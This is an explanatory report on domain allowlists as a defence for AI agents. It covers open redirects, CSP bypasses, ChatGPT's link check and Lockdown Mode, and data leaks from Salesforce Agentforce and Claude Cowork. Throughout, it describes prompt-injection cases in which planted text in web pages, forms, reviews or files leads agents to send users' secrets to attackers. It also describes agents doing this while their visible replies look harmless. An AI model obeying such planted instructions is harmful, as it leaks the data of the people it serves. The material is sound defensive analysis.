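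MITRE rates the likelihood of an open redirect being exploited as "Low", but warns that an exploit can lead to stolen passwords and malware. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, lists open redirects among the reports it normally closes as invalid.

Google also declines to treat a redirect as a security bug by itself. Its *Open redirectors* argues that the address shown when someone hovers over a link was never a reliable sign of safety. Google prefers to spend its effort on detecting phishing, and holds that a few well-monitored redirectors pose "very little practical risk". Its reward programme similarly declined a report quoted in *share.google returns HTTP 200 for HEAD but 301 for GET*, a post on a Google security forum, replying that fixing flaws that only help with deception does not make users much less vulnerable to deception overall.

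MITRE's low rating is compatible with Kopriva's 21% because attackers may ignore most open redirects and still send thousands of emails through a single one, as they did with Snapchat's. Google's confidence in monitoring is harder to reconcile with Kopriva's finding that phishers were using Google's own redirects. Those redirects work only with a valid token, but the tokens last a long time and work for anyone, so phishers can copy them from one email to the next.

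Google's main argument is reasonable when applied to people, since someone who falls for a redirect might well have fallen for a different link. It doesn't extend to software that checks only the first domain. A person can still notice the address bar or an odd request for a password, but the software has no other information to use. Researchers later got past ChatGPT's link check with a redirect on Bing. An open redirect is therefore a serious flaw for an agent whose allowlist checks only the first domain, though it is minor where nobody relies on that domain.

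### Domain allowlists for scripts

Google makes an exception for redirects that help an attacker get around a Content Security Policy (CSP). A CSP is a set of rules that a website sends to visitors' browsers, usually including an allowlist of domains from which the page may load scripts.

The rules are meant to limit cross-site scripting. If a site displays comments without cleaning them properly, an attacker can post a comment containing a script, which then runs in other visitors' browsers as if the site had written it. Even if the attacker manages to insert a reference to a script on their own server, a CSP stops the browser from loading it because the server's domain is not on the list.

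This only works if the listed domains serve nothing an attacker can use. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) tested that assumption on a Google search index of about 106 billion web addresses that Google had visited in the previous 20 days or so. About 1.7 million host names, or 0.16% of those in the index, had a policy. A million of them belonged to online shops that shared a handful of policies, so the researchers counted each distinct policy only once. That left 26,011 policies.

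They classed a policy as ineffective if it failed any of four checks:

1. It allowed scripts written directly into the page, without requiring a one-time value to approve them.
2. It did not restrict plug-ins such as Flash, which can also run scripts.
3. It allowed scripts from any host.
4. It listed a domain that hosted something an attacker could use to defeat the list.

For the fourth check, the researchers mainly looked for JSONP and AngularJS. JSONP is an older way of sharing data between sites, in which the server returns a script and whoever requests it chooses how the script begins. An attacker can use that choice to make an approved domain return the attacker's commands. The researchers found JSONP on 194,908 domains, and confirmed each case by changing the request and looking for the change in the reply. AngularJS is a popular programming library that runs commands it finds in a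 page's text. An attacker who can insert text into the page can load the library from an approved domain and have it run commands in that text. The researchers found copies of AngularJS on 101,330 domains.

Neither feature is a fault on the domain that hosts it. The domain's operator may never have heard of the sites that allowlist it, and has no reason to remove a feature that doesn't harm the domain's own visitors.

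| | All policies | Policies meant to stop scripts | Strict policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 26,011 | 22,425 | 2,437 |
| Allowed scripts written into the page | 84.38% | 87.63% | 0% |
| Did not restrict plug-ins | 12.04% | 9.40% | 14.28% |
| Allowed any host | 22.12% | 21.48% | 0% |
| Listed an unsafe domain | 75.81% | 79.17% | 41.65% |
| Failed at least one check | 94.72% | 94.68% | 51.05% |

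The best-known figure, 94.72%, is weaker evidence about domain lists than it seems, because most of those policies allowed scripts written into the page, which removes the protection whatever the list contains. The strict policies are a fairer test because they exclude every policy that allowed such scripts or allowed scripts from any host. Of these 2,437 policies, 1,015 still listed at least one unsafe domain. The true number is probably higher, since an automated search for a few known weaknesses will miss others.

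### Why longer lists did worse

The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the longest listed 512. Weichselbaum and colleagues could defeat 94.8% of the policies with 12 entries, but found very short lists "still quite safe". If every entry had the same independent chance of being unsafe, the figure for 12 entries would put that chance at

1 − 0.052^(1/12) ≈ 22%,

and a list of three would fail about half the time. That hardly fits "quite safe", so the entries on short lists were probably better than average. A site with a short list may name little beyond its own domain, while a long list tends to add popular outside services.

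Those popular services were the least safe entries. Of the 15 that appeared most often, allowing any one of 12 was enough to defeat a policy, and two more were enough if the policy also let scripts turn text into code. The researchers found no weakness in the remaining one. Most of the 15 belonged to large companies, including Google, that spend heavily on security, so a developer who judged the domains by their operators' reputations would have approved nearly all of them.

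Cleaning up the most popular domains would not have helped much either. Attackers could use the ten worst to bypass 68% of all the policies. If the operators of those ten had removed every JSONP page and copy of AngularJS, attackers could still have bypassed 66% through other listed hosts, because they need only one unsafe entry and most lists had several.

The standard's designers tried to make the lists more precise by letting a site approve a single folder or file on a domain, but redirects undermine this. After a redirect, the browser still checks that the new domain is on the list, but it ignores the folder and file name because checking them could reveal where another site had sent the visitor. If a site's list includes all of example.com and one file on a second domain, an attacker can use an open redirect on example.com to load any other file from the second domain. Weichselbaum and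 colleagues concluded that sites could not rely on these restrictions for security.

Developers also have to keep the list up to date. Google Maps Activities, a web application with four million monthly users, adopted a list-based policy in February 2015. Its developers made five major changes that year to keep up with the software it used, and the list grew to 15 long addresses. At least one of those addresses was still a JSONP page that an attacker could have used. A domain on a neglected list can also expire and become available for anyone to buy, as happened with the policy for Salesforce's Agentforce.

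### Approving one script at a time

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that sites approve individual scripts instead of domains. The CSP standard already offered two ways to do so.

A nonce is a new random string that the server creates each time it sends a page. The server puts the string in the policy and attaches it to every script that belongs on the page, and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. An attacker who slips a script into a comment cannot guess the string, so the browser won't run the script, even if it comes from a domain the site uses regularly.

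With a hash, the site puts a fingerprint of a script's text in the policy, and the browser runs the script only if its fingerprint matches. Changing a single character breaks the match, so hashes suit scripts that stay the same. Nonces also work for scripts that change, but a nonce approves a script tag in the page without checking the script's contents. If a site attaches a nonce to a script on an outside server, the site still relies on that server's operator to send the right script.

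Approved scripts often load further scripts, which lack the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed a setting called strict-dynamic, with which the browser also approves scripts loaded by approved scripts and ignores the domain list. Trust is again transitive, but it starts from scripts that the site's developers chose one by one.

The strict-dynamic setting also creates a new risk, because an attacker who can change the address from which an approved script loads another can run a script that a domain list might have blocked. A site can send two policies, one with nonces and one with domains, and the browser then requires a script to satisfy both, but the site would still have to maintain the domain list.

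Google Maps Activities switched to nonces with strict-dynamic without rewriting any code, because its scripts already carried nonces. Its developers had not needed to change the policy again by the time the paper appeared. By then, Google had also moved Google Photos and several other services to the new method. Other sites would first have to rewrite pages that mix scripts into their text.

The researchers worked for Google and had designed strict-dynamic. They expected nonces to stop a large majority of these attacks, based on Google's internal records of several hundred bugs. Their evidence against domain lists is stronger than their evidence for the replacement, which few sites had tried in 2016. That year, 0.92% of the policies used nonces and 1.65% used the most common type of hash.

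### From browsers to agents

A developer who gives an agent an allowlist of domains to read assumes that a respectable domain contains nothing an attacker can use. The same assumption failed in the CSP study. Longer allowlists are probably riskier for agents too, because each added domain brings features that its operator considers harmless but an attacker might use.

The percentages do not carry over to agents. JSONP and AngularJS are dangerous to a browser that runs scripts, whereas an agent that reads text is more at risk from comments, uploaded files and redirects, which the researchers did not count. A browser also always runs an approved script, while a model may ignore an instruction planted in a page. On the other hand, an attacker has to find a flaw in a website before its CSP matters, but can skip that step with an agent, which reads strangers' text as part of its ordinary work.

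Redirects are the easiest part to handle. The agent's fetching tool can stop at each one and compare the new domain with the allowlist, much as a browser does under a CSP. It has to check before contacting the new domain, because the address may already contain the user's data. It also has to catch pages that load normally and then forward the visitor with a script. The check will block some legitimate links that pass through click counters, and it would not have stopped the June 2026 campaign if both Microsoft's sign-in domain and ClickUp's file host were on the list.

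Approving items one by one is harder for an agent's developer than for a website's developer, who knows which scripts belong on each page. An agent often has to find pages that nobody chose in advance. Individual approval can still work for a narrow job. For example, a developer could allow an agent that looks up visa fees to open only one exact address on consulate.example. This would keep the agent away from the consulate's forum, but not from comments on the fees page itself.

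To exclude those comments with something like a nonce, the consulate's server would have to mark the text its staff wrote, and the agent's software would have to discard the rest. The agent could check the fee table against a hash without the consulate's help, but it would reject the table when the fee changed.

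## ChatGPT's link check, 2025 to 2026: from trusted domains to known addresses

An agent's software can check where every redirect leads and still leak private data, because opening a page sends its full address to the server. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request.

Suppose the visa agent has the traveller's passport number in its conversation. It follows an instruction in a comment on the consulate's page and opens an address on the commenter's own website, with the passport number added to the end. The page can be blank, since the commenter only has to read the number in the website's log. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it hides the address from the networks along the way but not from the commenter's server, which has to read it.

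The traveller may never notice the request. When a chat program displays an image, it fetches the image from an address, and a manipulated model can choose that address. The security company PromptArmor found a similar problem in messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, which can fetch a preview of a link as soon as it arrives. An agent can therefore leak data by writing a link into a message, before anyone clicks it. Data can also leak without an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents wrote their queries and one user's access key into a university website's log that anyone could read.

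### A check that always accepted Bing

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported the image problem to OpenAI in early 2023, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat that May with a Content Security Policy that generally stopped images from loading. OpenAI added a check called url_safe in December 2023, but outsiders had to work out how it decided which links were safe.

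Researchers at Tenable, another security company, tested the check and describe it in *HackedGPT*. The result seemed to depend on whether the domain was trusted, whether the address had a subdomain or extra parameters, and what the conversation contained. Links to bing.com always passed. But Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward the visitor to the listed site, so ChatGPT would accept a Bing link to a site it might otherwise have rejected.

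Tenable reported this to OpenAI on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. Tenable asked for updates six times between 17 December and 4 March 2025. OpenAI had still not fixed the problem when Tenable published its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, which rates the risk as medium.

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI said in reply to a separate report that it had improved the check's behaviour, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). The improvement apparently did not stop the bypass, because in November Tenable showed two attacks using it in ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI had released in August. SecurityBrief UK reported that month that OpenAI had resolved some of Tenable's findings but not others. Rehberger had also found ways past the check and describes one in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat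 History and Memories With Prompt Injection*.

OpenAI had another defence, which failed through transitive trust. ChatGPT used a separate model to read web pages. That model had no access to the user's memories or conversation, so a malicious page could not obtain them directly. But the model's answer went back into the conversation, and because ChatGPT relied on that answer, it could follow instructions that had come from the page.

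### OpenAI's case against trusted-site lists

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* explained a different approach. It accepted that allowing agents to open links only to well-known websites would help, but gave two reasons for not relying on this: redirects can defeat a check on the first domain, and strict lists produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, so people learn to click through the warnings without thinking.

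The argument about redirects doesn't apply to a tool that checks every domain along the way, which would normally have caught the Bing links.

The argument about warnings is harder to answer for a general assistant. Suppose an agent opens 50 pages a day and its list covers 90% of them. The user then sees

50 × 0.1 × 365 ≈ 1,800 warnings a year.

If one of these roughly 1,800 warnings concerns a real attack, a user who always clicks "open" will be wrong only once. Raising the coverage to 99% would reduce the warnings to about 180, which would be less annoying but would still train people to expect a false alarm. Some users will also misunderstand a rare warning. Willison (2025) observes in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* that, among millions of users, some will click without understanding the consequences, as did people who unknowingly published their conversations with Meta's AI app.

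Warning fatigue is a much weaker objection to a domain list when the agent's job is narrow. An agent that only looks up visa fees might need 20 domains, and its software can refuse all others without asking anyone.

### Matching the exact address

OpenAI replaced the question of whether a site is trustworthy with the question of whether an exact address was already public. Google had described a similar rule for Chrome's agent in 2025. OpenAI's version works as follows:

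1. A crawler, a program that explores the web by following links, scans public pages and records their addresses in an index. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that address in the index.
3. If it finds a match, the agent opens the page or loads the image.
4. If it finds none, the software tells the agent to try another website, or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.
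5. If the software shows a warning, the user decides whether to open the link.

An address ending in the traveller's passport number would fail at step 2, because the crawler could not have found it before the agent composed it. The software doesn't need to recognise the number, so disguising it would not help the attacker. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed, for the rest of that chat. This makes sense because the user chose to visit that address.

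OpenAI had moved towards this rule in stages. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a press report from January 2026, describes how the security company Radware got past an earlier restriction on links. OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails ChatGPT could open. A link could qualify, for example, by appearing in a well-known public index.

The new check and a domain list give different results for quite ordinary links:

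| What the agent wants to open | Domain list | Known-address check |
|---|---|---|
| A public article on an obscure site | Refuses or warns | Opens it if the crawler has recorded it |
| A newly composed address on a listed domain | Opens it | Avoids it or warns |
| An attacker's public page | Refuses unless the domain is listed | Opens it if the crawler has recorded it |
| A traveller's own booking page on a listed domain | Opens it | Avoids it or warns, unless the traveller supplied the address |

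The last row shows a drawback of the check. Many useful addresses are new or personal, such as search results for a particular date or a private link to a document. The crawler may also not have reached a notice the consulate published an hour ago. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of the addresses agents need are in the index, so it is unclear how much the check reduces warnings in practice.

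Redirects matter less under this rule than under a domain list. If the crawler has recorded a link on example.com that forwards visitors to another site, that link was fixed before the conversation began, so the agent adds none of the user's data to it, wherever it leads. The exception is a site where the agent is logged in, because the site's server can identify the user and could add a name or account number to the next address. The software would have to check that address too. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it handles redirects.

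A fixed check also doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of agents that read untrusted text, tested confidentiality rules given to the model. A rule against disclosing a secret "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. When the rule named particular behaviours without that general phrase, the leak rate was 48.8%. A developer who relies on finding the right wording can't be sure it will stop the next attack.

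The same study found no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT, although a model used through a programming interface, without the ChatGPT product around it, leaked in up to 100% of trials. The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT and did not attribute the difference to any particular defence. Even if the trials were independent, 48 successes would be compatible with a leak rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 6%,

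at the usual 95% confidence level. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack they tried.

### What the check doesn't cover

OpenAI promises only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself, not that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions. An attacker can publish a page, wait for the crawler to record it and then change the text, and the address will still match. The check therefore limits what an agent can send through an address, and a developer who used it as an allowlist for reading would let in much of the public web.

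Even the narrower promise has an exception. A manipulated agent can still reveal small amounts of information through its choice of which known addresses to open, as OpenAI acknowledges and Rehberger discusses. Rehberger still considers the check a significant improvement because it makes attacks more complex.

The check also protects only the requests that pass through it. In March 2026 OpenAI said the check, which it calls Safe Url, also covered page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, its browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations. When the software detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. Showing the information is better than a general warning, but a user might not recognise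 a disguised passport number.

Rehberger worries that some of OpenAI's own developers won't know about the check or use it. He had found that the ChatGPT apps for Macs and iPhones lacked the 2023 version. PromptArmor describes a similar gap in the pages where OpenAI's customers review their logs. In its example, a customer's app blocks a malicious reply and flags the conversation. An employee then opens the flagged conversation on OpenAI's platform, which displays the reply with its image, sending out the data the app had protected. Link previews cause the same problem outside OpenAI's products, because the messaging app makes the request and the agent's software can't stop it.

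### Relying on the crawler

A developer who uses a domain list relies on every listed operator to avoid features that could send data elsewhere. With the known-address check, the user relies instead on OpenAI's crawler and index. This is an improvement because the user already relies on OpenAI to keep the conversation private.

The crawler has to work without access to users' data. If OpenAI added addresses from private chats to the index, the software could treat an address containing a secret as public. OpenAI says the crawler has no such access, but its announcement describes no way for outsiders to confirm this. By contrast, outsiders can check the Certificate Transparency logs.

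Public addresses can also expose private data. *The Silent Spill* (2026) measured how often this happens, starting with 6,094,475 web addresses from public collections. A filter based on the wording of the addresses left 832,714, of which 149,450 still led to accessible pages with content. The researchers confirmed leaks of sensitive data at 12,331 of these, or about 0.2% of the original collection. The true share is probably higher, since the filter may have discarded some leaks and the researchers could not examine pages that no longer loaded.

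These leaks do not refute OpenAI's reasoning that a public address is much less likely to contain a particular user's secrets. An attacker who wants the traveller's passport number gains nothing from an address that contained it before the conversation, because the number was already exposed. But an agent could open a stranger's private document if somebody had carelessly published the link. Websites that publish their logs make this more likely, because a crawler may record addresses from those logs that were never meant to be public.

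A page's presence in a search index also doesn't mean that anyone has vetted it. Tenable's researchers got their own test websites into the index behind ChatGPT's search. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) also reports that a site could recognise OpenAI's crawler and show it different text from what other visitors saw. This would mislead a developer who assumed that OpenAI had inspected the indexed pages and found them safe, though it does not defeat a comparison of addresses.

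### Stopping live requests

In February 2026 OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a stricter option for people and organisations at high risk of attack. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The site's server therefore receives neither the address nor any indication of which page ChatGPT chose.

Willison (2026) welcomed the design when OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. Users who adopt it lose live browsing, agent mode and Deep Research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. A traveller could still look up a visa fee on a stored page, which might be out of date, but could not have the agent book an appointment. OpenAI warns in *Lockdown Mode* that a stored page can also contain planted instructions that distort the answer.

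Anthropic had a comparable rule for Claude. According to Willison (2026), Claude's fetching tool was supposed to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But it also followed links on pages it had opened, and the researcher Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. The attacker had written the pages, so their links were not independent evidence that an address was safe. OpenAI's index avoids this weakness by requiring that the crawler recorded the address separately, and it still lets the agent follow ordinary links between public pages.

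OpenAI had warned in June that Lockdown Mode could not guarantee protection against leaks and that new techniques might get around it. Researchers at the security company Check Point found one. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web page code that let chat data out even though Lockdown Mode had closed the route through browsing. 송's *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, about seven weeks before the details became public.

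## Agentforce and Claude Cowork: approved destinations that attackers could use

An allowlist for outgoing data is less precise than OpenAI's check of exact addresses because it checks only the domain. It works well when the attacker's domain isn't on the list, but researchers got data out of Salesforce's Agentforce and Anthropic's Claude Cowork through approved domains.

### An experiment with a small model

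In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay tested an agent that automatically read any page the user linked to. The agent ran on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is small by current standards. The user always asked for a summary, and the agent's conversation contained a secret, such as an access key. The page contained instructions to send that secret to the researchers' server.

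The researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page, linked to the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. Data reached their server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), including 238 of the 240 where they asked for the whole secret and 185 of the 240 where they asked for pieces. The agent never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

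In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's visible reply was harmless. A safety check that read only the replies would have missed them.

Lan and colleagues then compared defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| A rule in the prompt against obeying web text | 66.7% |
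| Labels and rule together | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every attempt. This result was almost guaranteed, because the attacker's domain was clearly not among the list's four entries. The test did not cover an attacker who can receive data at a listed domain. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers could do this through hacked websites or open redirects.

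Some of the paper's other figures are doubtful. It reports that a piece of the secret appeared in the first request in 26.3% of the split attacks, but within the first three requests in only 15.8%. By the paper's own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first. A filter for suspicious words caught the secret in 23.3% of runs, yet nothing leaked in the rest, and the paper doesn't explain why.

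The researchers also acknowledge that they made the attack easy: the secret was in plain view, the agent had minimal instructions, and they tested only web requests on one model. They suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Figures in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* suggest the opposite. On an outside benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how often the best current models would leak the secret.

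### Agentforce: an approved domain for five dollars

Companies use Agentforce to build agents that work with their customer records. Some of those records come from a contact form on the company's website, which anyone can fill in. In 2025 the security company Noma put instructions in the form's description field, which accepted up to 42,000 characters. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent also collected the email addresses of other potential customers and sent them to Noma's server in an image URL.

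Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have blocked the image, but Salesforce had let one of the policy's approved domains expire, and Noma bought that domain for $5. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw was rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce began enforcing a new list on 8 September, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Noma published its findings on 25 September. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes what attackers could have done but reports no actual theft.

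Salesforce regained the expired domain and corrected its policy, as Willison recounts. It then introduced a compulsory feature called Trusted URLs. Administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that, in Agentforce's chat, Salesforce replaces any unlisted address with a placeholder before the agent's reply appears, leaving no image for the browser to load or link for the employee to click.

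This protects only what the agent displays. An agent that can also send email needs other controls, such as human approval. In April 2026 an incident monitor recorded another leak through prompt injection in Agentforce, along with one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio (OECD, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, 2026).

### When a listed domain changes hands

Salesforce had good reason to trust the domain while it owned it, but nobody reviewed that trust when the registration lapsed. In its report *ForcedLeak*, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum, Noma notes that an expired domain "retains its trusted status" under its new holder.

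An expired domain is much easier to exploit than a hijacked one. The attackers who took over country domains in 2026 had to gain control of registry records, while Noma only had to register the expired domain to become its rightful holder. The name lookup was then correct, and any certificate authority could properly issue Noma a certificate. Of the checks in the earlier cases, only specifying the expected key would have exposed the change of holder, and few developers do that for a domain that serves images.

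The risk also grows with the list. Suppose a list has 50 domains, each with an independent 0.5% chance per year of lapsing without anyone noticing. The chance that at least one lapses in a year is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%,

and over three years it is about 53%. These figures are invented, but a developer can lower the real ones cheaply. A company can keep renewing its own old domains for as long as they appear on any list. For other people's domains, it can record who holds each one and when the registration ends.

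### Claude Cowork: another customer's account

Anthropic's API domain never changed hands, so renewal checks would not have helped Anthropic. Cowork, the company's agent for office work, reads and edits files in a folder the user chooses. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. By default, that machine could contact only a short list of domains. Willison (2026) says this restriction was meant to protect users from data theft by prompt injection.

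The list included Anthropic's API domain, through which software uses Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. But any Anthropic customer can store files through the same domain. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a document with hidden instructions that made the agent upload a user's file to someone else's Anthropic account. The test file was a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval. PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and in a separate test got the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records.

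Johann Rehberger had already found the weakness in the Claude.ai chat service. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged Rehberger's report but did not fix the problem. Anthropic had warned users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and that ordinary users could not be expected to recognise an attack.

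Anthropic first acknowledged the risk and promised changes to the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. In a fuller account published in late May, Anthropic wrote that it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because listing a domain lets the agent do anything that can be done there. Listing the API domain had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

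The fix is a proxy, a program in the virtual machine that inspects outgoing requests. It passes a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the token issued for that Cowork session, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The token works much like Hardy's capability because it ties permission to use the service to one account.

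Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly", and later that its custom allowlist proxy was the part that failed. The second description is more useful to other developers. The proxy worked as intended, but its designers had it check the domain and not the account.

The two cases need different remedies:

| Check | Agentforce's expired domain | Cowork's shared domain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the certificate valid? | No help: the new holder can get one | No help: the certificate was Anthropic's |
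| Does the same party still hold the domain? | Would have caught it | No help: Anthropic held it throughout |
| Is the exact address already public? | Should have caught it, since the address contained new data | Little help: the data was in the uploaded file, not the address |
| Does the request use the user's own account? | No help: loading an image needs no account | Would have caught it, and is now the fix |

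### The case for short lists

Neither case is a reason to do without sending allowlists, because with no list an attacker could have sent the data to any server instead of having to find an expired domain or a shared service.

*Building Browser Agents* argues that companies should build narrow agents with strict allowlists instead of general-purpose ones. In its example, an agent that copies customer data into Salesforce can reach only the customer database and Salesforce. The paper maintains that this prevents leaks to third parties whatever instructions the agent encounters. That claim is too strong, because it holds only if no attacker can receive data at either domain. The paper's author founded a company that makes browser agents, and so has a commercial interest in the question.

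The argument for narrow agents depends only partly on the list, though. The paper also proposes a research agent that can use LinkedIn and public search but has no access to email or local files. It may well encounter an attacker on LinkedIn, but it can reach little data worth stealing. An Agentforce agent can't be protected this way, because it needs customer records to do its job.

Willison supports blocking the ways out for a more general reason. He calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and thinks the last is usually the easiest to remove. He also holds that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Even at the 0.1% rate Anthropic reports for single attempts, an attacker who sent the same planted message to 10,000 agents could expect about

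10,000 × 0.001 = 10 successes.

Asking users to approve each action is not a reliable substitute. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests. When Anthropic confined the agent's commands to a sandbox with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%.

Users can also pass an attack to the agent themselves. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. The colleague gave it to Claude Code, which followed a buried instruction to send login credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic's defences in the model are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped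 the attack.

A list of approved web domains does not cover every way data can leave. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that made an agent leak files through emails and chat messages, with a high success rate even on Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that can send messages also needs a list of permitted recipients or a person to approve each message.

### Choosing the entries

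PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) offers four questions for judging a domain:

1. Can any customer of the service get their own address under the domain and see who visits it?
2. Can an agent submit data there using an attacker's account key?
3. Can an agent submit data to a place on the service that an attacker controls, such as a form?
4. Does somebody untrustworthy control the domain itself?

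A "yes" to any of these questions means that data could reach an attacker. PromptArmor also advises against wildcards, entries that cover every name under a domain. A company may need only its own storage on a cloud service, but a wildcard for the whole service also allows storage that an attacker rents there. The company should list the exact name of its own storage instead.

Anthropic's API domain would have failed the second question. Agentforce's domain would probably have passed all four when Salesforce first listed it, but failed the fourth after Noma bought it. The questions therefore need to be asked repeatedly, but PromptArmor's advice doesn't specify how often.

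The criteria also exclude much of what a programming agent uses. PromptArmor raises concerns about GitHub, where programmers share code, and npm, a store of JavaScript packages, because anyone can open an account and publish on either. A company could copy approved packages to its own server and list only that server. This takes work, but the agent would no longer need a domain where strangers can receive data.

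A supplier's own instructions can lead administrators to list a shared service as trusted. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses the main Google Docs domain as its example of a trusted address. PromptArmor warns about that domain because it also hosts forms that anyone can create. Administrators who follow the example approve much more than their company's own documents, though this does not show a flaw in Salesforce's product.

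### Keeping the list outside the model

A developer can write a list of approved destinations into the model's prompt or have separate software enforce it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) shows why the prompt is the wrong place for the list. The researchers built a test concert website with an assistant that fetched event details from web addresses, then tried to make the assistant open internal administrative pages that outsiders could not reach.

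Without a list of permitted addresses in the prompt, the result depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.3 followed requests typed into the chat in all 40 trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time. When the researchers added a list and told the model to refuse all other addresses, every typed attack failed on all seven models they tested.

Next they planted text in a concert review stating that the list had been extended. The assistant read the review when an ordinary user asked about the event. Llama 3.3 treated the list as extended in 10 out of 10 trials, and the other six models never did. The model reads a list in its prompt as text, so other text can appear to amend it. If separate software holds and enforces the list, nothing written in a review can change what the agent can reach.

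The planted review worked on Llama in 6 of 10 trials without the list and in all 10 with it. The list may have made the attack more effective, but the difference could easily be chance, especially as the researchers ran each set of ten trials within a single conversation. The zeros for the other models are also weak evidence, because even if the trials were independent, ten failures in a row would be compatible with an attack success rate as high as 26%.

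Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call prompt rules a guardrail and recommend putting the real boundary in the application and the network. The model would output which concert to look up, and ordinary code would build the address from an approved list. The network would block everything else. They tested neither measure, and their attacks tried to reach internal pages, not to send data out. In the closest test, by Lan and colleagues, rules in the prompt still let data out in more than half of the runs, while a list enforced by software let none out.

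The software that enforces the list should also have no way to grant exceptions at the model's request. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction, or a tired user's click, can lead to a command running outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and no part of the system could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the part that handles the conversation with the user out of the virtual machine. The code that Claude runs stayed inside, under the same limits on files and network access.

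## SPIDES, 2026: trusted sites that show other people's text

Claude Cowork leaked files because strangers could receive data at an approved domain. Strangers can also publish at approved domains, so an agent that reads only approved sites still reads text that the sites' operators did not write.

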